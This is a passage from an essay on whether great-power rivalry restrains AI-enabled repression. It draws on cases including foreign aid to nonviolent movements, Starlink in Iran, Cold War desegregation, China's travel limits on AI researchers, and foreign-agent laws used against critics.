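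In the same data, nonviolent campaigns were less likely to succeed during the Cold War than before or after it, while violent ones succeeded more often than they had before it. This counts against the view that the public gains allies when powers compete. However, the result rests on only 94 nonviolent campaigns, and the superpowers supported dictators as well as their opponents. The measure of aid also leaves out covert support, so it would have missed the CIA's money for Solidarity.

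In *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2021) tried to find out which kinds of outside help work. They collected 25,265 publicly reported instances of support, covering all 67 nonviolent campaigns with revolutionary aims between 2000 and 2013, the earlier campaign against apartheid in South Africa, and five countries without such campaigns for comparison. They also interviewed more than 80 people about eight of the uprisings.

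Two-thirds of the instances of this support went to governments, often as grants meant for civil society, while about 4 percent went to activists in the movements. Financial aid made up 82 percent of instances. Training in organising and nonviolent tactics made up only 0.4 percent (109 instances), but it was the only kind of support consistently associated with better results. Movements whose members had received more training before a campaign began drew larger crowds, suffered fewer deaths and saw more defections. Training at the height of a campaign was associated with a higher chance of winning.

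Direct funding had worse results, and its only significant association was with smaller crowds. Support from foreign governments was associated with fewer deaths but not with victory, while support from armed groups was associated with more deaths and with failure. The interviews gave a more favorable picture of funding than the statistics did. Activists in several countries valued small sums that came without paperwork and left the decisions to them.

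These are correlations, and trainers may have chosen movements that already looked promising. Chenoweth and Stephan reply that training was also associated with good results when it took place before a campaign, when nobody could yet see who was winning. This weakens the objection, but an experienced trainer can probably spot a well-organised group years in advance. Chenoweth and Stephan also ran several hundred statistical models, and although they report only the patterns that held up across many of them, 109 instances of training are weak evidence for a general rule.

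By contrast, an earlier study by Evan Perkoski and Chenoweth linked foreign assistance to a higher risk of massive crackdowns. Chenoweth and Stephan think its measure was too crude, because it recorded only whether a foreign state had funded a campaign directly. Sudan shows how both findings could be true. In 2012 a newspaper allied with President Omar al-Bashir accused the National Endowment for Democracy of links to the CIA and published the names of the groups it funded. The government then shut down several of them. Meanwhile, Sudanese living abroad were sending money and equipment that helped activists considerably.

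The choice of years is a bigger problem for the question of rivalry. Chenoweth and Stephan picked 2000 to 2013 partly because the United States had no equal then, so they did not have to account for a contest between great powers. Their results cover a period when the main supporter of such movements had little to fear from anyone. Conditions were very different between 2022 and 2026, when Iranians had to use foreign help.

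### Iran, 2022 to 2026

After Mahsa Amini died in the custody of Iran's morality police in September 2022, protests spread across the country and the government restricted the internet. The United States relaxed sanctions so that technology companies could serve Iranians. SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, which bypasses Iranian networks because each user's terminal, a small dish, connects directly to satellites. By the end of that year, about 100 terminals were working in Iran. An Iranian trade association estimated in early 2025 that more than 30,000 people were using the service, about one in 3,000 Iranians.

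A former Israeli prime minister said in June that Israel had smuggled some of the Starlink terminals into Iran to help anti-government protesters, but that Benjamin Netanyahu's government had not followed through on the plan (Cornwell and Scheer, 2026, *Israel smuggled Starlink systems into Iran, former PM says*).

During the mass protests of January 2026, Iran's government cut the country off from the global internet for three weeks. Starlink, one of the few ways left to get online, was seriously disrupted. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who runs Iran's national cyberspace centre, later called this the country's first successful operation against the terminals, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). He had an interest in exaggerating, but users reported the disruption at the time.

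An Al Jazeera report in Dominican Republic Post's *Iran targets Starlink as 'tool of war'* (2026) describes how Iranian authorities attack the service. They jam the signal and broadcast false GPS positions, which makes new terminals slow to set up. They also watch for Starlink addresses connecting to Iranian apps, so people who open a local banking or taxi app may reveal themselves as users. Patrols and drones look for the dishes, and police raid the shops that sell them. Using or owning a terminal carries six months to two years in prison, and importing or distributing terminals carries up to five years. If prosecutors add an espionage charge, the penalty can be death.

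Iranian police say they seized 997 terminals and detained 163 people in four months, according to TRT Haber's *İran polisi*. If the trade association's estimate is even roughly right, most terminals are still in place, and jamming and fear probably limit their use more than the seizures do. A deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, seems to agree that the police cannot find them all. He said in September that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead (Digital Impact Lab 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). That would also stop factories, tills and the government's own cameras. Satellite internet could eventually make shutdowns very disruptive for the state, but with one user in thousands, it is still far too rare to do so.

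War has made life harder for the people this equipment was meant to help. During Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, an Israeli air strike hit Tehran's Evin prison, where Iran holds many of its political prisoners, and killed at least 71 people, including inmates and visiting relatives. Iranian police later said they had arrested 21,000 suspects during that war. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the Iranian government shut off the global internet for 88 days, more than four times as long as during the January protests. In October a government spokesperson was still citing wartime conditions and the threat of cyberattacks to explain why officials were deliberately slowing the internet, according to Radio Farda's *رئیس مرکز ملی فضای مجازی مدعی شد سامانه‌هایی برای مقابله با استارلینک*.

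Open support from a country at war with Iran has also made the terminals more dangerous to own. In September Netanyahu held one up at the United Nations and praised it for giving Iranians access to information. Aghamiri calls Starlink a "tool of war" for espionage and command. *Starlink* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, uses the Israeli admission of smuggling to present the network as a threat to national sovereignty. Even Iranians who bought a terminal only to call family abroad now own a device publicly linked to an enemy leader. The CIA had spared Polish printers this kind of public link by working through intermediaries.

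### What surveillance AI changes

Most of Iran's measures against Starlink don't require AI. Jammers, false GPS signals, police raids and control of the national network would have worked much the same way ten years ago. Iran is therefore good evidence that a determined state can block foreign help, but weaker evidence that it needs AI to do so.

AI matters more once people protest in person. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that Iran had installed face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university and was using drones to enforce the dress code. Equipment from abroad can help people organise a protest, but it can't hide their faces when they arrive. If the police can identify thousands of marchers from video and visit them one by one over the following month, a large crowd gives each person less protection. Nonviolent movements depend on crowds, and cameras may keep people away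 even if no one interferes with the foreign help.

Polish smuggling would be harder today, though perhaps not as hard as it seems. Each courier in the 1980s was one traveller among millions, so a system that searched for couriers would also raise the false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. But investigators usually have a lead. Once they have caught one courier, they can use software that joins phone records, border crossings and bank transfers to list the people the courier met. The intermediaries who hid the CIA's role were safe partly because nobody could check so many connections by hand.

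Foreign help has also become easier to detect. A satellite terminal, unlike printing ink, has to transmit a signal to work. Training, which has the best record in Chenoweth and Stephan's data, also leaves traces. A week-long workshop in a neighbouring country creates records such as passport stamps, hotel bookings and location data that places the participants' phones in the same room. Online courses avoid the border, but students have to use a connection that their government may be monitoring.

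Technology could reopen some of these routes. Newer satellites can connect directly to ordinary phones, so users may eventually not need a rooftop dish that could be found. Capable AI models now run on laptops without an internet connection, so an isolated activist can still get translation and technical advice during a shutdown. These tools make it easier to reach a movement and easier for the movement to use the help. They do much less to help it survive the government's reaction, the stage at which surveillance AI does most of its damage. In the five-step example, raising two of the 80 percent chances to 95 percent while the last stays at 20 percent increases the overall chance of success only from about 8 percent to 12 percent.

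### Who gets help

Whether any of this applies to a particular country depends on the outside power's motive. Shay's *Into the Fray* uses the same records of support, extended to 2014, to study why states back nonviolent movements abroad. Most of the backers were liberal democracies, which suggests that ideals play some part. But governments seldom supported a movement against a regime they were aligned with, and democracies were less willing to help when they depended on the regime economically.

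This supports part of the restraining view. Opposition movements are more likely to have foreign support when their ruler is on bad terms with powerful democracies, so rivalry produces help that would not otherwise exist. People whose ruler is friendly with those democracies get little of it. Sudanese activists found that American and European pressure on al-Bashir was weak because his government was cooperating on counterterrorism and migration.

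A foreign government acting out of self-interest can still help an opposition movement. Reagan wanted to weaken the Soviet Union, and Poles got a free press as a result. But weakening an enemy and helping its people sometimes require different things. If Stephan and Chenoweth are right, a state can hurt a rival more for the same money by arming rebels than by helping peaceful protesters. Yet Chenoweth and Stephan found that when outsiders support armed groups during a peaceful campaign, fewer people take part, fewer soldiers defect and the campaign is less likely to win. The Israeli government sent terminals to Iranian protesters, failed to follow through, and then went to war. Whatever the military case for that war, it led to the Iranian government's longest internet shutdown of the year.

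Domestic politics can also change a government's motives for supporting groups abroad. Congress raised the National Endowment for Democracy's yearly budget from $180 million to $300 million in late 2019, according to NDI, which the endowment funds. In early 2025 the Trump administration withheld the endowment's funding. Boot's *While Musk dismantles a pro-democracy group, America's enemies cheer*, a newspaper column that opposed the move, reported that the endowment had to suspend payments to about 2,000 groups in 100 countries. In March 2025 the government also cancelled its grant to the Open Technology Fund, which pays for tools that get around censorship, but reversed the decision after the fund sued.

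The endowment went to court too, and in August 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to release money it was withholding. The administration requested no funding for 2026, but Congress appropriated $315 million. The interruption was harder on the endowment's partners abroad, because a small newspaper in exile cannot stop paying its staff for six months and then carry on as before. The CIA's $2 million in 1983 mattered because it came in Solidarity's worst year, and a backer whose support depends on a lawsuit can't promise to deliver money when a movement most needs it.

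These cuts came as American competition with China over AI was intensifying, so rivalry does not guarantee help even from the country with the most to spend. China's dissidents are especially poorly placed to get foreign support. The United States and its allies have a motive to help them, but they trade far more with China than they ever did with communist Poland or Iran. If Shay's findings hold, that trade will discourage democracies from helping people who live under the world's most extensive AI surveillance.

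## Reputation abroad and the possibility of leaving

Other countries can restrain a government without sending its opponents any money or equipment. A government that wants allies needs a good reputation abroad, and may treat its own people better to get one. Its people can also compare their lives with those in a rival country and, if the border is open, move there. In the ledger, a bad reputation raises penalties from abroad (P), and departures raise the loss of taxes, work and service (L).

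### Segregation as a foreign-policy problem

After 1945 the United States wanted to lead a world in which most people were not white, while many of its states segregated Black citizens by law and kept them from voting. *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988), by the legal historian Mary Dudziak, uses State Department files to trace the trouble this caused. In August 1946 the US embassy in Moscow sent home a translated Soviet article on lynching that described how a mob had murdered four Black people in Georgia the month before. By 1949 the embassy counted race among the main themes of Soviet propaganda about America.

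Criticism of American racism also came from outside the Soviet Union. Indian newspapers covered it closely. After a trip to the South, Helen Vlachos, a writer for a conservative Greek daily who was usually friendly to the United States, called race the country's Achilles heel. In 1947 Haiti's agriculture minister went to Biloxi, Mississippi, for a conference, but the hotel told him he could not stay or eat with the other guests because he was Black. He left without attending the conference.

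In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the Black plaintiffs in Brown v. Board of Education, the Supreme Court case on segregated schools. The department argued that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills", and it included nearly two pages from Secretary of State Dean Acheson on the damage abroad. According to *Brown as a Cold War Case* (Dudziak, 2004), harm to foreign relations was the only reason the department gave for taking part.

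The Supreme Court ruled in May 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, and within an hour the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, was sending the news to Eastern Europe. The justices were familiar with the argument that segregation hurt America's reputation abroad. When Justice William Douglas visited India in 1950, the first question he heard was why America tolerated lynching. But the Court's opinion did not mention the Cold War, and Dudziak does not claim that the Cold War decided the justices' votes.

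### Managing the image

The ruling did more for America's reputation than for Black schoolchildren. In 1955 the Court told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", which let many of them delay for years. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend Central High School, and the foreign press praised him. Arkansas then passed a law that let officials decide case by case whether a child could change schools, which allowed them to preserve much of the segregation. The Supreme Court upheld similar laws in other Southern states. Dudziak found that foreign newspapers that had followed Little Rock in detail did not cover those decisions.

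AI-enabled repression is more like the paperwork than the troops. A mob outside a school can be photographed, but there is little to photograph when software flags someone's messages and an official quietly refuses that person a job. Suppose that AI has cut enforcement (E) to 1, while L is 5 and backlash at home (D) is 2. If open repression brings penalties of 3 from abroad, the total is 11, more than the benefit of 10, and the ruler holds back. If a quieter method brings penalties of only 1, the total is 9 and the ruler gains by repressing. Foreign opinion may therefore lead a government to use quieter methods rather than repress less.

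Governments can also protect their image by silencing the people who damage it. The singer and actor Paul Robeson was one of the most famous Americans in the world when the State Department took away his passport in 1950. Grant's *Patriotism and Black Internationalism* quotes the department's worry about the "diplomatic embarrassment" that "such a political meddler" could cause abroad. Robeson told a congressional committee in 1956 that officials wouldn't let him travel partly because he spoke in other countries about injustice against Black Americans, according to the transcript in History Matters' *You Are the Un-Americans, and You Ought to be Ashamed of Yourselves*. He got his passport back in 1958, after a Supreme Court ruling on the right to travel. Another activist, William Patterson, went to Paris in 1951 to give the United Nations a petition accusing the United States of genocide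 against its Black citizens, and officials seized his passport when he came home.

Both men also had communist sympathies, which made them targets of the anti-communist purges regardless of what they said about race. Even so, the State Department's concern about embarrassment shows that competing for foreign opinion gave the government a reason to repress critics as well as to reform.

It also gave moderate activists a reason to keep their distance from Robeson. Smithsonian Magazine's *What Paul Robeson Said* reports that the State Department pressed leaders of the NAACP, the main organisation behind the school lawsuits, to answer him publicly. In July 1949 the baseball player Jackie Robinson told Congress that Robeson's views were silly, and that Black Americans had been angry about segregation long before there was a Communist Party. The Justice Department later quoted his point about segregation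 to the Supreme Court in a brief against segregated railway dining cars.

### Who deserves the credit

The law professor Derrick Bell gave the best-known explanation of why reform came when it did. His theory of interest convergence is that Black Americans make progress towards equality only when white Americans also stand to gain. In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, Bell (1980) argued that the two groups' interests had briefly converged and made the *Brown* decision inevitable. Huq, a law professor in Chicago, notes that the interests Bell had in mind included presidents' wish for credibility abroad. The theory implies that rights won this way are insecure, because the interests that produced them can diverge again.

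The main reply is that Black Americans won these changes by organising, and that the pressure they put on the government would have existed without the Soviet Union. The NAACP had been suing for years over segregated education. In November 1947 an adviser warned President Truman that he could lose Black voters to his opponents, and in 1948 the labour leader A. Philip Randolph called for civil disobedience against segregation in the armed forces. Truman ordered the forces to desegregate that year and won a close election.

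Foreign protest alone could achieve very little. By January 1947 the US embassy in London had received 302 messages against the death sentences of two 14-year-old Black boys in Mississippi, and three members of Parliament had telegraphed Truman. The state's governor, who was not responsible for foreign policy and did not answer to British voters, refused clemency.

Dudziak treats the two explanations as complementary. Foreigners heard about segregation largely because local people organised against it, and this attention then gave those people leverage in Washington. She rejects the idea that the Cold War was good for the movement, since it ruined some activists and limited what others could safely say. It also helped segregationists, many of whom called integration a communist plot. Governor Herman Talmadge of Georgia dismissed the argument about propaganda, asking, "Who cares what the Reds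 say?"

Bell's theory is better at explaining why the federal government sided with the plaintiffs than why they sued in the first place. Both accounts also depend on courts, elections and newspapers that could turn embarrassment abroad into pressure at home, and a dictator faces much less of that pressure.

For rivalry to restrain a government, the countries it is courting must also be willing to hold its repression against it. Many people in India and West Africa saw American segregation as an insult to themselves, but governments have reacted less strongly to China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom police in the Xinjiang region track with surveillance AI. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report about abuses there. Indonesia, Pakistan and Senegal, all with large Muslim majorities, voted with China.

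### East Germany's open border

Some 3.5 million people, about a fifth of the population, left East Germany before August 1961. Most could simply cross into West Berlin, and West Germany treated them as its own citizens.

For a time their departure restrained the government. In June 1953 the Soviet leadership ordered East Germany's rulers to stop forcing farmers into collectives and to ease the pressure on churches and small businesses. Moscow cited the 447,000 people who had fled since the start of 1951. But the rulers kept the higher production quotas they had imposed on workers, and when workers rose up on 17 June, Soviet tanks crushed the uprising. By 1960 the government was forcing farmers into collectives again, and more people left.

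On 13 August 1961 East Germany closed the border in Berlin and began to build the Wall. Up to 300,000 people a year had been leaving. For the rest of the decade about 2,300 a year escaped, and at least 140 people died at the Wall before it fell. The government had accepted a terrible reputation to keep its workers, so neither its reputation abroad nor the possibility of leaving protected the public when the two restraints conflicted. The Stasi roughly quadrupled its full-time staff between the early 1960s and the late 1980s. The Wall cannot explain all of that growth, but people who disliked the Stasi's expansion could no longer easily leave.

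The government later found that it could gain from letting selected people go, because a ruler who controls the border can get rid of critics and still keep engineers. In 1976, while the dissident singer Wolf Biermann was on tour in the West, East Germany took away his citizenship so that he could not return. West Germany also paid for the release of political prisoners, which made jailing them a source of income. Between 1984 and 1988 about 30,000 people a year left East Germany, most of them with official permission.

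In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it while protests grew in Leipzig and other cities. The Wall opened in November. The economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote the classic account of how leaving and protesting affect each other, had originally expected departures to weaken protest by removing the most dissatisfied people. East Germans were able to leave because Hungary, a member of their own bloc, stopped enforcing the border closure and Moscow did not intervene. As with Solidarity's negotiations in Poland, this happened when Cold War rivalry was easing.

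### Chinese AI researchers

AI researchers should be very well placed to use the threat of leaving. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Companies also compete fiercely for AI researchers, and in 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

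The Chinese government has responded partly by making it harder to leave. In early 2025 officials advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes reports from May 2026 that China had stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, amid fears that Western companies would poach them. *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor, reports that by September leading researchers, start-up founders and managers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba needed permission from the central authorities even for a short private trip, and that the limits had been extended to their spouses and children. Including families matters because researchers who get abroad are much less likely to stay there if their children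 are still in China.

China also introduced broader rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Officials can bar citizens from leaving for breaking technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years after returning, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said ordinary travellers had nothing to fear. The rules do target a minority, but a term as broad as "national security" could also cover a Chinese citizen who criticises the government at a conference overseas.

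These travel limits are mainly meant to protect technology and are not themselves AI-enabled repression, but they weaken a restraint on it. A researcher who could move to California might refuse to work on a censorship system, or at least bargain over it, though refusing is harder for one whose whole family needs permission to take a holiday.

AI competition makes rulers depend on a few skilled people, but they are few enough to stop at the border. East Germany had to wall in about 17 million people to keep its doctors and engineers. China can put a few thousand names on a list at the airport and let nearly everyone else travel, which is far cheaper than a wall and does much less damage to the country's reputation.

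### The other side of the border

People who want to leave also need somewhere to go, and the United States has become less welcoming. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against academics. Several of the cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022. Since 2020 a presidential order has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 the government said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields, although President Trump later said he wanted 600,000 Chinese students to come. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

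Some of these measures respond to real theft. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) notes that each country has accused the other of stealing its AI capabilities. But the measures also restrict the people whose departure would hurt China most. West Germany could welcome an East German doctor with little worry about what the doctor knew. When an American company hires a Chinese AI researcher, it gains a rare employee, but the US government sees the researcher as a possible spy.

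The two countries' restrictions differ. The United States mostly limits who may enter, and its own researchers can generally go where they like, though since October 2022 Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. A Chinese researcher may also move to Canada, Britain or Singapore. Still, each government's fear of the other has made it harder for researchers to move between the two countries with the most advanced AI.

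### Exiles within reach

Governments can still reach people who get out. In 2018, researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, found that spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada, and linked the operator to Saudi Arabia. Abdulaziz had been exchanging messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered in Istanbul that October. Governments also threaten exiles' relatives at home, which requires no advanced technology once officials know who the exile is.

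AI makes that first step easier. A small team can use language models to read exiles' posts in many languages, summarise their meetings and write messages that impersonate their friends. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users had worked on software for monitoring protests in Western countries. According to the users' own material, the software sent reports to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The case is therefore better evidence of an attempt to sell or build such a system than of harm to any particular exile.

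Rivalry gives host governments a reason to protect exiles from rival countries. In April 2023 US prosecutors charged two men with running a secret Chinese police station in Manhattan, and one later pleaded guilty. Exiles from friendly countries have less protection. In 2021 US intelligence agencies concluded that Saudi Arabia's crown prince had approved the operation to capture or kill the exiled journalist Jamal Khashoggi, but the US government did not sanction the prince himself.

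So rivalry can make it easier for a dissident from a hostile country to emigrate if they have little technical knowledge. AI researchers find it harder, because their own government fears losing what they know and the receiving government fears what they might take back. The possibility of leaving therefore does less to restrain repression of researchers, for whom that restraint should be strongest. Most Chinese citizens can still leave if another country will admit them, but their government loses less when they go if it is automating their work.

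## How a foreign threat is used to justify repression

A government that worries about what its researchers might take abroad can turn the same suspicion on its critics. Leaders usually begin by naming a foreign threat, and much of the public gives them the benefit of the doubt, at least for a while. Officials then link their domestic opponents to the enemy, and legislators grant powers that they would refuse in calmer times. The powers remain after the threat fades because agencies have come to rely on them and politicians don't want to be blamed for the next attack.

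In the ledger, these steps raise the benefit of repression (B) and lower the backlash at home (D). In the earlier case, rivalry made people more valuable, so costs of 11 outweighed a B of 10. If the ruler uses that same rivalry to convince people that the opposition works for the enemy, B might rise to 11 and D fall from 2 to 1. Costs would then be 10, less than the benefit of repressing the opposition.

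### How far the public rallies

In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller described what is now known as the rally-round-the-flag effect, in which American presidents gain support during international crises. George W. Bush's approval in Gallup's polls rose from 51 percent just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90 percent two weeks later. By the end of October Congress had passed the Patriot Act, with one senator voting against it. By 2006 Bush was less popular than he had been before the attacks, but that year a secret court began letting the National Security Agency use a section of the law to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

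Rallies on this scale are rare. Bradley Lian and John Oneal studied 102 occasions between 1950 and 1984 when presidents used military force, and found that the average change in their approval was zero. The political scientist Richard Brody argued that much depends on opposition politicians, because a president's support rises when they stop criticising and falls when they start again. After the 2001 attacks, Darren Davis and Brian Silver found that Americans who distrusted the government were less willing to give up civil liberties, however threatened they felt.

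AI rivalry has produced no shock like the September 11 attacks. Few people are frightened when a Chinese model tops a leaderboard, so a government that wants exceptional powers because of AI will find it harder to persuade the public.

### The Red Scare and COINTELPRO

Soviet spies did operate in the United States in the 1940s. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr count about 350 people in the country who had secret ties to Soviet intelligence, mostly during the Second World War. The government's response affected far more people. In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees. Over the next nine years, the government dismissed about 2,700 people and some 12,000 resigned. In 1950 the head of the board that reviewed these cases told senators that checks on about three million people had found no cases of espionage.

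Prosecutors also charged about 140 Communist Party leaders under the Smith Act of 1940, which made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force. The Supreme Court upheld the first convictions in 1951, during the Korean War. In 1957, after the war had ended and Senator Joseph McCarthy had been discredited, the Court ruled that prosecutors had to show that defendants had urged people to act, not merely to believe something. The prosecutions largely stopped after that ruling.

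The Justice Department had less success with the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law aimed at Nazi agents. In 1951 it used the law to prosecute W.E.B. Du Bois, the 83-year-old Black writer and civil rights activist, as Reason (2026) recounts. Du Bois had led a small group that circulated a petition against nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union also supported the petition. The judge acquitted him because prosecutors had not shown that anyone abroad directed the group. The department took a much more limited approach to the law afterwards, according to Reason.

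When the courts made open prosecution harder, the FBI turned to secret methods. In August 1956 it began COINTELPRO, a programme to disrupt the Communist Party. The party was already collapsing, from about 75,000 members in 1947 to only a few thousand by the end of the 1950s. As it shrank, the bureau added new targets, including Black organisations, the Ku Klux Klan and students who opposed the Vietnam War. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, pressed employers to fire people and planted stories in newspapers. A Senate committee later counted 2,370 such operations.

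The foreign threat gave officials a reason to watch people who had little to do with it. In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr. because one of King's advisers had been close to the Communist Party. A year later the FBI sent King an anonymous letter that he took as an attempt to drive him to suicide.

Starting in 1967, the CIA looked for foreign control of the anti-war movement and repeatedly told the White House that it had found no significant evidence of it. Presidents Johnson and Nixon were convinced that foreigners were behind the protests, so they told the agency to look harder. The agency eventually indexed about 300,000 names.

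The FBI closed COINTELPRO in April 1971 because burglars had taken files from its office in Media, Pennsylvania, the month before and mailed them to newspapers. Congress investigated in 1975 and 1976, and in 1978 it required warrants for most wiretaps aimed at foreign agents inside the country. American institutions did correct the abuse, but only 15 years after it began, and they might have taken much longer without the burglary.

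### Xinjiang

Starting in 2017, the Chinese government detained a million or more people in Xinjiang, by most outside estimates. Nearly all were Uyghurs or members of other Muslim minorities. The government had treated the region harshly for decades, so that history alone does not explain why it moved from pursuing suspects to detaining people en masse for "re-education".

In *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020), Sheena Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici proposed an explanation for China's repression of Uyghurs. Between 2014 and 2016, Chinese officials began to see actual contact between Uyghurs and militant groups in Syria and Southeast Asia, which had previously been a theoretical danger. Uyghurs were fighting in Syria, and in August 2016 a suicide bomber attacked the Chinese embassy in Kyrgyzstan. Officials also concluded that ordinary Muslims in China were more open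 to recruitment than they had thought. They described extremism as an infection and set out to inoculate the population. This would explain why they detained people who had done nothing violent, relied on indoctrination, and put so much pressure on Uyghurs abroad.

The main rival explanations are:

- **Violence inside China.** Nearly 200 people died in riots in Ürümqi in 2009, and attackers killed 31 people at Kunming railway station in March 2014. But the worst attacks came well before 2017, so they fit the timing poorly.
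- **A new regional leader.** Chen Quanguo took over Xinjiang in August 2016 after running a dense policing system in Tibet. He explains many of the methods, though Beijing chose him and kept him in place.
- **Assimilation.** Some Chinese scholars and officials had long wanted to weaken minority identities. This explains measures that have little to do with terrorism, such as the drive to reduce Uyghur births.

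Greitens and colleagues accept that other factors mattered but argue that the foreign danger best explains the timing of the change in strategy. Leaked speeches complicate that explanation, because Xi Jinping was already demanding a struggle with "absolutely no mercy" in 2014. The speeches also show Xi worrying that militants in Afghanistan and Central Asia would strike China, which suggests that the fear was genuine but older than the change in strategy. A genuine fear can still lead to a response far out of proportion to the threat. Leaked Islamic State registration forms listed 114 fighters from Xinjiang, and even the highest official claims, of about 5,000 Uyghurs in Syria, would be one for every 200 people detained.

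The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system in Xinjiang, combined records from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits to help officials choose whom to detain. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it directed officers to people who used unusual amounts of electricity, avoided the front door or had WhatsApp on their phones. Links abroad also counted against people, including having relatives in, or having travelled to, any of 26 "sensitive" countries. According to a leaked bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training" and arrested 706.

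Many of the platform's rules were crude, and it did not save much labour. Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year after Chen arrived. But the software gave officials far more suspects than informers had, and a reason to visit each of them.

Xinjiang is an imperfect test of international rivalry because the danger came from militants, not another state. But other governments still affected how well the justification worked. The United States declared the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, a terrorist organisation in 2002, when it wanted China's help against al-Qaeda. It took the group off one of its terrorist lists in 2020, when relations were poor, and said there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. The Chinese government had gained an excuse from cooperation with the United States and lost it once the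 two countries were rivals, but by then the camps had been running for more than three years.

### Foreign money as grounds for control

Vladimir Putin blamed the United States for the protests that followed Russia's disputed parliamentary election of December 2011. In July 2012, two months after he returned to the presidency, Russia passed a law requiring organisations to register as "foreign agents" if they received money from abroad and engaged in political activity. In Russian, the phrase suggests spying. Golos, which had documented fraud in the election, was the first organisation fined under the law. The case was based on prize money from Norway that Golos said it had sent back.

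Parliament then removed the law's limits one by one. From 2014 the Justice Ministry could register groups without their consent, and later amendments covered media outlets and individuals. Since December 2022 officials have been able to register people and groups for being under "foreign influence", without showing any foreign money. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the law in June 2022, three months after the Council of Europe expelled Russia, and the Russian government ignored the judgment.

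Georgia's ruling party tried to pass a similar law in 2023, withdrew it after large protests, and passed it in May 2024 over the president's veto. The law required organisations that got more than 20 percent of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". The party said that outsiders wanted to drag Georgia into war with Russia, whose troops have occupied about a fifth of the country since 2008. The government was using fear of Russia to justify a law that fell mainly on groups with American and European funding.

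Georgians protested again after the government suspended talks on joining the European Union in November 2024. Police used face recognition to identify people who had blocked the road outside parliament, and fined them 5,000 lari (roughly $1,800) each. A foreign-agent law of this kind deprives those people of lawyers and reporters who might help them, which makes surveillance AI more effective even though the law doesn't mention it.

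In 2025 Georgia added what its leaders called an exact copy of the American FARA, with prison terms of up to five years. But Georgian prosecutors and judges would apply it, so the opposition had little reason to expect the acquittal that Du Bois received in the United States.

### Opponents of data centres in the United States

In June 2026 Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to block American AI infrastructure. In his letter, which Klippenstein (2026) published in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, Cotton alleged that a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was trying to manipulate public opinion on data centres. His chief example was Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing groups in the United States, and he complained that nobody in the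 network had faced charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Days earlier, senior Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on similar claims. By the end of the month a grand jury was investigating a donor who appears to be Singham, according to the single unnamed source in Crozier (2026), *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*.

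On 14 September, President Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a 'conspiracy'* (2026). In a later post, he said the government would be "looking for BAD" using the existing justice system. Klippenstein treats this as part of a campaign against critics. But Reuters' *Trump says there is a 'sick conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026) reports that Trump had also spoken of prosecuting AI companies, so he may have meant those companies.

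On 16 September the Justice Department issued a public notice reminding citizens and noncitizens that they must register if they act "as an agent of any foreign power to carry out any public activity". The department gave the example of "public demonstrations designed to further the propaganda or other goals" of that power (quoted in Hampton, 2026, *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*). The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The department added that it protects the First Amendment rights of people who express their opinions publicly.

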